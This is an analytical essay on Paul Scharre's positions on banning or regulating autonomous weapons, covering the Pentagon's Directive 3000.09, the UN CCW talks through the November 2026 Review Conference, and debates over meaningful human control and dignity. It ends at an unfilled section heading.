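# Paul Scharre on banning or regulating autonomous weapons

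## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and Scharre's part in them

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely to work and that setting no new limits on them is dangerous. He wants states to agree on a standard of human involvement in the use of force, and to ban or regulate the worst cases. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that picks and attacks its own targets after a person has switched it on. Governments have discussed how to deal with these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014.

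Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Issued in November 2012, it was the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and published the book *Army of None* in 2018. His advice to diplomats has much in common with the directive.

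### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person. Selecting a target means deciding that the weapon will attack a particular object or group of objects. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if the machine rather than a person makes that decision, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

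The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches video on the ground and chooses what to hit, even if an autopilot keeps the aircraft level. Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that most of the drones at the front in Ukraine were remotely controlled in this way. When many missiles are coming in at once, a warship's crew can switch its missile defence to an automatic mode, in which the system detects the missiles and shoots them down by itself while people watch and can stop it. Countries have had this kind of supervised autonomy since at least the 1980s, and under the directive such a system counts as an autonomous weapon. So does a drone that a unit launches towards an area to look for tanks and destroy any it finds, with nobody watching it or choosing which tank it hits.

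In the same interview, Scharre described an autonomous weapon as one "making its own decisions on the battlefield about who to kill". This is vivid but looser than the definition in his own directive, which also covers missile defences on ships, though these mostly shoot at missiles rather than people.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw for homing missiles. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. A missile that finds its target after launch still qualifies if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the intended target is the only one in the seeker's view. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how a crew uses it. For ten years the directive left "specific target group" undefined. The January 2023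 revision specified that the term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) called this the revision's most significant clarification. It makes the tank-hunting drone clearly autonomous, because the unit that launched it had chosen a type of target rather than a particular group.

A newer dispute concerns software. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), want the definition to cover the whole chain that leads to an attack. According to Small Wars Journal's summary in *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), they object that the directive focuses on what the munition does and so misses the programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and sequence fire across hundreds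 of platforms. The objection has force, because if an operator clicks through a list of targets drawn up by software, each missile may still count as semi-autonomous on the grounds that a person formally made the selection. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, favoured updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

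The directive's central clause requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The clause does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often think it does. It expressly covers autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further approval, so requiring approval for every shot would forbid weapons that the rest of the directive regulates.

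People can exercise judgment before a weapon engages a target. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defence, for example, has judged that an attack is likely, that the system can tell missiles from airliners well enough, and that nothing else in range will set it off. To support this judgment, the directive sets requirements for testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a period that fits the commander's intentions, or else stop or prompt a human for more input.

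Most of the directive is about who inside the Pentagon has to agree to a weapon. Three kinds could go through ordinary procurement under the 2012 text:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or massed attacks, so long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as some electronic jamming.

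Anything else needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. This included antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which target people and which the directive did not prohibit. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive this senior review, but not the legal review. The directive was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which were not allowed to choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators.

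Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the requirement for a human "in the loop" that officials and think tanks keep citing "doesn't even exist". Scharre likewise told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers talk about keeping humans in the loop, and many believe in it, but it is not official policy. A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026, telling the news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". That is true only if the loop includes the decision to launch or activate the weapon, which is not what most people understand by the phrase.

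There is a case for a word as flexible as "appropriate", since a missile defence with seconds to react and a drone searching for targets over a town need different kinds of oversight. But an outsider cannot tell from the clause alone which weapons would fail it. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the phrase with recognising the value of human judgment, but criticised that year's revision for failing to clear up ambiguities it had inherited.

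The Department of Defense did change other parts of its directive in 2023. Weapons must now stay within a geographic area as well as a timeframe, which Scharre read as ruling out autonomous weapons with no limits in space and time. But the revision also dropped the requirement that people be stationed beside supervised defences. Scharre pointed out that those people had been able to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The directive is now under revision again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

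### How the Geneva talks work

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The convention is a framework with five protocols, each on a kind of weapon, so those who want a treaty on autonomous weapons within the CCW are in effect asking for a sixth protocol.

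The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. A large majority can favour a text and still fail to adopt it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that this happened in November 2026, when Russia refused a mandate to "negotiate" rules. The consensus requirement also leads delegates to soften drafts long before any final decision, so that the most reluctant states will accept them.

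In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the UN's term. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and their reports went to the formal meetings of the parties. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met on the subject in November 2017 and has met every year since. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces this history. Despite its name, the group is also open to states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Scharre, a think-tank researcher, could therefore address it, but he had no part in its decisions.

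The need for consensus has also held the group back. Its 2020 round ended in April 2021 without an agreed report, and later that year the group could not agree on how to record its discussions.

### What Scharre told delegates

Scharre made statements for CNAS in April 2015 and April 2016, and spoke under his own name in November 2017. On all three occasions, he neither called for a ban nor opposed one outright.

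CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* came on 17 April 2015, after a week of discussion. By the centre's account, delegates had been talking about different things. Some had in mind missiles with better targeting and a wider search area, while others meant machines with human-level cognition. States also disagreed on whether autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that appeals to the public conscience in cases treaties do not cover. CNAS warned against "rushing to judgment" and told delegates that autonomous weapons "generally do not yet exist". That claim shows how unsettled the vocabulary was, because navies had used supervised autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them, for decades.

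CNAS did find one point of agreement, which was that no member had suggested that force needs no human control at all. It then argued that the law of war binds people and that weapons are tools, a legal argument that Scharre's later contributions build on. In its view, asking whether an autonomous weapon could itself comply with the law, for instance by weighing military advantage against civilian harm, treats the weapon as an agent. CNAS thought it better to ask whether people could use the weapon lawfully. This shifts attention from the machine's abilities to what its user knows and intends, and it leaves room for lawful uses of quite simple autonomous weapons.

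It also leaves room for sophisticated ones. CNAS cited a leading researcher who had reported that week that computers could recognise more than 1,000 categories of object and beat people at recognising faces. Computers might one day be better than soldiers at telling a person with a rifle from a person with a rake. CNAS concluded that delegates should look for ways to use autonomy that make force more lawful and more discriminate. It did not take a side on a ban, but its advice to wait worked against states that wanted a treaty before armies had fielded these weapons.

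The following year, CNAS argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), dated 11 April, that arguments for a ban based on the present state of technology "make little sense" because technology improves. Sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians, for example, might help a weapon avoid civilians. This answers the argument for a ban that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. It does not address the objection that a machine should not make the decision to kill however well it performs, and CNAS did not claim that it did.

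The 2016 statement was also the most specific of the three about what people must contribute. It said they need enough time and enough information about the weapon, the targets and the context to make an informed decision that an attack is lawful. They must also remain able to decide when the weapon is no longer appropriate and the attack should stop. CNAS added that this does not require real-time supervision or perfect information, since commanders have neither with many existing weapons, such as cruise missiles. Without real-time supervision, however, the second requirement is harder to meet, because a person who is not watching a weapon may not know when to stop it. CNAS partly addressed this problem by saying that militaries must limit a weapon's autonomy so that a failure would not be catastrophic.

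Scharre addressed the Group of Governmental Experts on 15 November 2017, during the first week it met. He told delegates that no nation had said it would build autonomous weapons, but that the technology already allowed it for simple missions. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), he illustrated the pace of change with the board game Go. When the delegates last met, in 2016, the AI company DeepMind had recently produced AlphaGo, which learned from 30 million human moves and beat the top human player. A month before the 2017 session, DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and, after three days of playing against itself, beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

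The Go example supports a claim about the speed of progress in AI and little else. Go has fixed rules and hides nothing from either player, so mastering it is poor evidence that a machine could pick out a combatant in a crowd. Scharre used the example only to ask what might be possible in five or ten years. Given that uncertainty, he warned that states that renounce a technology may lose automation that could make war more humane, but also that a "headlong rush into a future of increasing autonomy", without discussion of where it leads, is not in humanity's interest. He asked delegates to start with the human side of the question, which does not change: "What role do we want humans to have in lethal decision-making in war?" He asked them to imagine having every technology they could wish for, and then to consider which decisions they would still leave to people, and why.

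He took no side on a ban here either. A state could answer his question by concluding that people must choose every human target, which would amount to a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. It could also conclude that a commander's decision to launch is enough.

Scharre told the same meeting that it mattered little whether states spoke of "meaningful", "appropriate" or "necessary" human control or judgment, so long as they worked out what they meant by it. This was sensible advice, since states could have spent years debating the adjective. But the wording mattered more than his advice suggests. In his 2023 commentary, Scharre described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a centrepiece of the US position at the UN, and wrote that it would have been very significant if the Pentagon had changed the phrase.

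In the report on its 2017 session, the group affirmed that international humanitarian law, the existing law of war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and said that the human element in lethal force needed further consideration. Its November 2024 working draft included a prohibition on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

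## A comprehensive treaty, existing law, or limits on the worst weapons

Governments at the CCW agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Most of them want a new treaty, as does Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012. The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough. Scharre disagrees with both sides, though he is closer to the campaigners than his criticism of them suggests.

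### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition and worked out much of its legal argument with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The argument begins with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Many fighters wear no uniform, and a soldier in uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender, so an attacker often has to judge people's intentions as well as their appearance. Human Rights Watch (2021) doubted that a machine could read the tone of voice, body language and local customs these judgments depend on. It had similar doubts about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. It argued that weighing the two takes moral reasoning and that a small change in the facts can change the result, so nobody can program a machine for every case in advance.

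CNAS told delegates in 2016 that better technology might weaken both arguments, but the moral argument does not depend on how well the weapons perform. In a submission to the UN secretary-general, Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it choose whom to kill strips those people of their dignity. An artillery shell cannot understand the value of a life either, so the argument has to rest on who chose the target. Human Rights Watch had already addressed this in 2021 by quoting the scholar Peter Asaro, who argues that dignity depends on how a decision is made and who makes it, "not simply the final outcome".

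Autonomous weapons also raise the question of who is accountable for a mistake. A court can punish a commander who orders an unlawful attack. But Human Rights Watch argued that if a weapon killed civilians in a way its operator could neither predict nor control, convicting the operator would be legally difficult and arguably unfair. It added that a civil suit against the manufacturer would also face obstacles.

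The campaigners expect these weapons to spread beyond war. Bonnie Docherty, a lecturer at the Harvard clinic and an adviser to Human Rights Watch, predicted in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that law enforcement and border control would use them too. In those settings, human rights law permits killing only as a last resort to protect life. A police officer can try to talk an armed person into giving up, but an autonomous weapon cannot.

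A government could accept all of this and still argue that states need only read the existing rules strictly, without a new treaty. Human Rights Watch gave two replies. First, the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions assumed that only humans would apply force, so the law does not require meaningful human control. Second, governments interpret the existing rules differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that some states may therefore build and use weapons that others consider unlawful. The second reply is the campaigners' best legal argument because it holds whichever interpretation is correct.

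### Prohibitions and regulations

The campaigners now want regulation as well as a ban. The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, including the missile defences that navies have used for decades. It would prohibit weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The rest would remain legal under rules meant to keep them under meaningful human control. A ship's missile defence would probably be allowed. A drone that hunts tanks might be too, if its users limited its area and time of operation tightly enough.

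Human Rights Watch had set out this structure by 2021, but Stop Killer Robots still uses the older language alongside it. The coalition asks visitors to the website where it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* to back "a treaty banning killer robots", and also describes its policy there as a call for new law "to ensure human control over force".

Scharre wrote in February 2024 that around 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban. Three months later, Human Rights Watch reported that more than 110 wanted a new treaty. At least part of the gap must come from governments that would accept binding rules but do not want to outlaw the whole class of weapon.

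By 2026 the campaigners were willing to start negotiations on a draft that did not meet all their demands. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva on 1 September, Docherty welcomed the draft's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" and urged states to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form. The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and Docherty said that it should, but that this change could wait for negotiations.

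### The case for existing law

Human Rights Watch named India, Russia and the United States as the most notable opponents of a new treaty in 2021. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) listed the United States, Russia and Israel. Their legal argument has merit, because distinction and proportionality already bind whoever plans an attack, whatever the weapon. A commander who has no idea whether a drone will hit soldiers or farmers is already forbidden to launch it, so a treaty would add nothing in that case. If a commander can use the drone lawfully, a ban would only take away a lawful weapon, perhaps the one that would kill the fewest civilians.

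The United States developed this last point in a 2018 working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts. The paper listed humanitarian benefits such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, and uncrewed systems that can hold their fire because no soldier's life is in danger. Scharre accepts some of this in his 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*. He wrote that autonomous weapons could conceivably spare civilians by hitting combatants precisely, but that a state that wanted to punish a population could send them out in large numbers to kill thousands at a time.

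The ICRC, a guardian of the law of war, does not think existing law deals adequately with the particular risks of these weapons. General rules require an attack to be lawful, but they do not specify, for example, how much a commander must know about a drone that will search a district for an hour before it strikes.

Opponents of a treaty have been willing to fill such gaps with non-binding guidance. In 2021 Portugal suggested a non-binding compendium of existing rules. It said this need not rule out a later treaty, but several opponents of a treaty backed the idea as an alternative, according to Human Rights Watch. The Philippines called the exercise a "distraction".

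The main American effort of this kind is a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The United States led more than 40 countries in endorsing it in late 2023, and by February 2024 over 50 had joined. It sets out general guidelines, such as adequate testing to reduce the risk of accidents, but bans no weapons. Human Rights Watch called it "completely insufficient". Scharre viewed its principles more favorably, but he pointed out that it doesn't meaningfully restrict what he considers the most dangerous uses, including antipersonnel autonomous weapons and autonomy in nuclear operations.

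### Why Scharre expects a total ban to fail

In 2017, critics of the ban campaign usually complained about its wording. That year, the World Economic Forum's article *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* noted that thousands of AI and robotics researchers had called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" without defining the words. Weapons had gradually become more automated over 70 years, so the line a ban would draw was less clear than it first seemed. The article also said that ban advocates had made "meaningful human control" contentious by treating the phrase as another name for a ban. It recommended starting from the role of the human, as Scharre did in very similar words in Geneva that November.

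In his book *Army of None*, published the following year, Scharre set out four options for addressing that question. States could ban fully autonomous weapons, ban only those that target people, agree on rules of the road, or adopt a general principle about human judgment in war. By 2024 he had concluded that attempts to ban autonomous weapons entirely are "likely futile", as he wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* article.

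He gave three reasons. The first is military value, which the war in Ukraine illustrates. Most drones there depend on a radio link and a pilot, so each side jams the links and hunts the pilots. A drone that finds its own targets needs neither, so the enemy has to destroy the drone itself. The second is that nobody yet knows how much harm the weapons would do, and governments do not like to give up something useful because of uncertain claims about the future. The third is that Russia and the United States firmly oppose a ban, which in his view would be meaningless without the major military powers.

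The first two reasons are hard to reconcile. Scharre wrote that the military value and harms of autonomous weapons were unknown because nobody had fully developed them. A few pages later, he concluded that their value was "simply too great" for a ban. These views are consistent if he means that governments expect a large advantage and will not renounce the weapons before finding out whether they provide it. But then his forecast depends on what governments believe, which could change if the weapons perform poorly or cause terrible harm.

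Scharre's description of the other side was also out of date. He asked states to get past a "simplistic and misleading choice" between banning all autonomous weapons and having no restrictions. The campaign's slogans encourage that description, but Human Rights Watch had been asking for a mix of prohibitions and regulations for more than two years. His objections apply fully to a total ban, but less clearly to a treaty that would leave missile defences and some tank-hunting drones in service.

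Scharre still thought that time to regulate was running out. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. No one had independently verified the claim, but he thought the necessary technology certainly existed. He also worried that when one military automates to find and strike targets faster, its rivals feel forced to do the same, and people gradually lose control. He cited the Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui, who has imagined a battlefield "singularity" at which combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions and commanders have to leave even the planning of campaigns to machines.

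### Five narrower measures

Scharre proposed five measures, which states could pursue together or separately and in different forums. Three of them develop options from his book.

Scharre would begin with a minimum standard of human involvement, much like the one CNAS put to delegates in 2016. It would require a person to have enough specific information to determine that an attack is lawful before authorising it. States could add that any use of an autonomous weapon must be limited in area, time and targets. He would accept this standard as a binding rule, adopted through the CCW or the UN General Assembly, or as a political declaration.

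Scharre acknowledged that such a standard would "legitimize" autonomous weapons whose users follow it. Campaigners fear that voluntary codes would do this, and Human Rights Watch said such codes would "only pave the way for a future of automated killing". But the treaty Human Rights Watch wants would also legitimize some autonomous weapons, because it would regulate those it does not prohibit. On this point, the two proposals differ mostly in legal force, and in the campaigners' additional prohibition on weapons that inherently escape human control.

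The second measure is a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons before their use becomes widespread. Scharre judges that the harm they could do far exceeds their military value. The campaigners also want this ban, but the Pentagon's directive does not go that far.

Scharre also wants countries to share good practice in testing military AI. The United States already explains to other governments how it reviews the legality of new weapons, without releasing the reviews, and he thinks it could explain its test methods in the same way. This is the least contentious of the five proposals because it builds on the 2023 declaration and would not require any country to give up a weapon.

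Scharre wants countries to agree to keep nuclear weapons under strict human control. The United States and the United Kingdom both adopted such a policy in 2022, and he suggested that they persuade the other nuclear powers to do the same, ideally through a joint statement by the five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia and China had made no such commitment when he wrote. Russia particularly concerned him because it was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone and its officials had said in 2018 that Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, was still working. If Perimeter's sensors detected a nuclear attack and the leadership did not respond, the system would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a bunker.

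The fifth measure would give autonomous drones common rules of the road. Scharre's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which helped reduce unplanned encounters between the US and Soviet navies. When a Russian fighter brought down an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, people were flying the drone remotely and could decide how to respond. An autonomous drone would follow its programming, so one programmed to fire back could escalate a crisis without anyone deciding to.

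### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide, among other things, whether to start negotiating a treaty. Since 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts had worked under a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, reported in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that by early September more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations. The United States and Russia then weakened the text at the group's final session that month.

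The proposals before the conference differed widely on timing and legal force. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol over two years, and a dozen states wanted to finish it in one. The United States suggested five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left open whether the result would be legally binding, a Human Rights Watch official told Reuters. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also put the number at around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

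Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group critical of the outcome, tracked changes to the text over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording not agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Although that wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed.

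The last sessions were closed, and Thöni said only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", without naming them, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold attributes the final objections to Russia. Reuters also attributed the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition, which makes his account more credible. The United States had opposed binding rules throughout and, according to Løvold, helped to weaken the earlier drafts.

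The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, and Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that the law forbids from those that states can regulate. But the instrument may not be binding, and any party can still block it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that the glass might be half empty.

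Scharre had called the CCW's consensus rule "a recipe for dysfunction" and predicted that Russian and American opposition would prevent a ban. The conference supported both claims. It also hurt the prospects of his own approach, because Russia refused even a text that mentioned prohibitions and restrictions without stating which weapons they would cover or whether they would be legally binding. That text could have accommodated both a minimum standard of human involvement and a ban on antipersonnel weapons. The CCW has adopted neither, and Russia gave no sign at the conference that it would accept partial limits more readily than a general ban. But the American offer of talks on a non-binding text leaves room for the political version of his standard.

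The conference also did not test Scharre's claim that autonomous weapons are too valuable for a ban to succeed, because no government had to choose between joining a treaty and keeping the weapons. Governments might face that choice in another forum. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that the CCW had "run its course", and that like-minded states working through the General Assembly or on their own could produce a strong treaty in 15 months or less. When the conference ended, Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials also wanted states to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Russia would have no veto in such a process, but neither Russia nor the United States would have to join the treaty.

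## How much human control an attack needs

Scharre and the campaigners both want people to control the use of force, so much of their disagreement is about what counts as control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 report on UK policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Scharre has tried to define what it means ever since the Geneva talks took it up. He began with what a person knows when launching a weapon, and later added limits on what the weapon may do after launch.

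### Control over existing weapons

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre started from the weapons that armies already have. They reasoned that states would never adopt a definition of meaningful human control that outlawed weapons they use without controversy, and that such a definition would not show what autonomy changes. They criticised a 2014 definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group, which asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off an attack quickly. They replied that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that a person who throws a rock cannot call it back.

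They then looked at how people control attacks on land, at sea and in the air. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and leaves the missile to guide itself. They thought the pilot was still in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation. They contrasted the pilot with someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about any of the shots. A year later, Roff and Moyes (2016) made the same point to delegates in Geneva in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any substantive sense.

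Horowitz and Scharre concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context;
- the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

Human control, as Horowitz and Scharre saw it, does not require a person to pick each target. They counted the supervised missile defences of at least 30 countries as under human control, because people set their rules of engagement, switch them on and watch them. They also did not require a way to recall a weapon after launch, a requirement they thought lacked "feasibility and precedent".

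CNAS presented the same components to delegates in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (15 April 2015), but took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept. An article on the website Just Security called the three criteria "merely a starting point" and left open the level at which control matters. When a squad clears a building, for example, the commander who sends it in and the soldier who shoots both make meaningful decisions.

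Basing the standard on existing practice keeps it realistic but assumes that existing practice is good enough. If armies get used to approving targets that a computer suggests, they could call that control too. The requirement for enough information is the main safeguard against this, but it is the least precise of the three requirements.

### A radar in the desert and a rifle in a town

A pilot who fires a missile at another aircraft knows what it is meant to hit. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016), people would still program and launch a fully autonomous weapon, but it would then choose its own targets over a wide area, within preset parameters. What the person knew at launch could be too general, or could be out of date by the time the weapon attacked.

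In Foreign Affairs in 2024, Scharre proposed a standard that addresses this problem by calling for anyone authorising an attack to have "specific and sufficient information" about the weapon, its intended target and the conditions it will operate in. He also suggested adding limits on area, time and targets, which would help keep that information accurate until the weapon strikes.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars in a stretch of desert for one hour. Scharre (2018) classed an existing weapon of this kind, Israel's Harpy, as fully autonomous. It circles over an area and attacks radars. The commander does not know which radar the drone will hit, or exactly where. But radars give off signals, and tests can show how reliably the drone distinguishes military signals from civilian ones. Reconnaissance can show whether anyone lives in the area, and that probably won't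 change within the hour. The commander can therefore judge in advance that any attack the drone makes is likely to be lawful.

The same drone could fail the standard over a city. Scharre gave 80,000 Hours the example of an autonomous weapon that correctly identifies an enemy tank but does not account for the hospital next to it. A mission lasting days could also fail it, because people and equipment move.

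Now suppose that the commander sends a drone into a town, also for an hour, to attack armed people. Scharre called it "a super hard problem" to tell whether a person holding a rifle is an enemy combatant, even if AI learns to tell a rifle from a rake. Civilians may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and someone with a shovel may be a fighter who has just planted a bomb. The commander cannot know at launch whether the people the drone will find are combatants. Shrinking the area or shortening the mission would reduce the number of mistakes, but the commander still would not know this.

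A soldier who was a lawful target when a drone took off may also have surrendered by the time it arrives. Scharre wrote in 2024 that machines are less likely than people to reliably tell whether a soldier is surrendering or pretending to. Because this problem doesn't arise with targets such as radars, he suggests banning antipersonnel autonomous weapons while allowing some that attack vehicles and equipment. In *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), Article 36 also called for a ban on systems that target people directly.

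Scharre's argument is strongest in a town and weaker on a front line that civilians have fled, where almost anyone a drone finds is a soldier. There, the case for a ban is mostly about the danger to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Scharre also did not estimate the military value of these weapons, though he thinks the harm would outweigh it. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of piloted drones against soldiers, so both armies might well want versions that keep working when jammed.

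### Vagueness and responsibility

A government could commit to "meaningful human control" without changing what it does. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Scharre's 2024 standard is more specific, but it still depends on how much information is "sufficient". Existing law is similarly vague, since it sets no number of civilian deaths that makes an attack disproportionate, but it still binds commanders. The limits on area and time could be more exact, because a treaty or a military order can specify one hour or ten square kilometres, though Scharre did not propose any figures.

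A person who sets exact limits may still not have decided whom to kill. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wrote of drone operators who "selected a target category, not a victim". Like Human Rights Watch, he thought it would be hard to prosecute a commander for deaths nobody could foresee, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

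Horowitz and Scharre argued that a clearly identifiable person must decide to deploy lethal force, and that this person can be accountable without pulling the trigger. That works for the radar drone, because its commander can foresee what kind of thing it will hit. It works badly for the drone in the town, because its commander would be held accountable for deaths that nobody could have assessed beforehand. The 2024 standard forbids that launch, but it includes no method for proving in court what the commander knew.

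Scharre also sees a danger that the law cannot easily address. He told 80,000 Hours that automating attacks could slowly erode people's sense of responsibility, even if they still push the button and authorise each attack.

### Dignity

Some opponents of these weapons would object to them even with better information and sensors. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross", in a joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A weapon that targets people has to represent them through data such as weight, heat or sound, and Human Rights Watch argued in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) that killing on that basis dehumanises violence. It added that such weapons could discriminate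 by age, gender or race, through deliberate programming or algorithmic bias.

Scharre gives more weight to accuracy. He told 80,000 Hours that there is a "super strong argument" that AI could reduce suffering in war, because humans kill many civilians through war crimes, accidents and imprecise weapons. In the Second World War, air forces devastated whole cities to hit the factories inside them. Guided bombs made that unnecessary, and the American public came to expect far fewer civilian deaths. He acknowledged that the argument holds only for militaries that try to spare civilians.

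But Scharre also thinks people should bear some moral responsibility for killing. He called this a harder argument to make, because the burden falls on a small number of soldiers. Friends of his who served in Iraq and Afghanistan still suffer from mental and moral injuries. Even so, he asked what war would become "if no one slept uneasy at night", and whether wars would be more likely or more deadly.

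Scharre is mostly concerned here with the people who kill and with what war does to a society, while Human Rights Watch is concerned with the dignity of the people killed. This difference affects how long a ban would last. Scharre's case for banning antipersonnel weapons rests largely on the mistakes machines would make, so it would weaken if they could reliably recognise combatants and acts of surrender, while the dignity argument would still apply.

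However, the dignity argument does not easily justify a ban that covers people but not vehicles. Such a ban would protect a soldier on foot, but it could still allow an autonomous drone to destroy a tank with three soldiers inside, none of whom anyone had chosen to kill. Scharre can justify the distinction more easily, because a tank is easier to identify than a combatant.

### Speed, jamming and "flash war"

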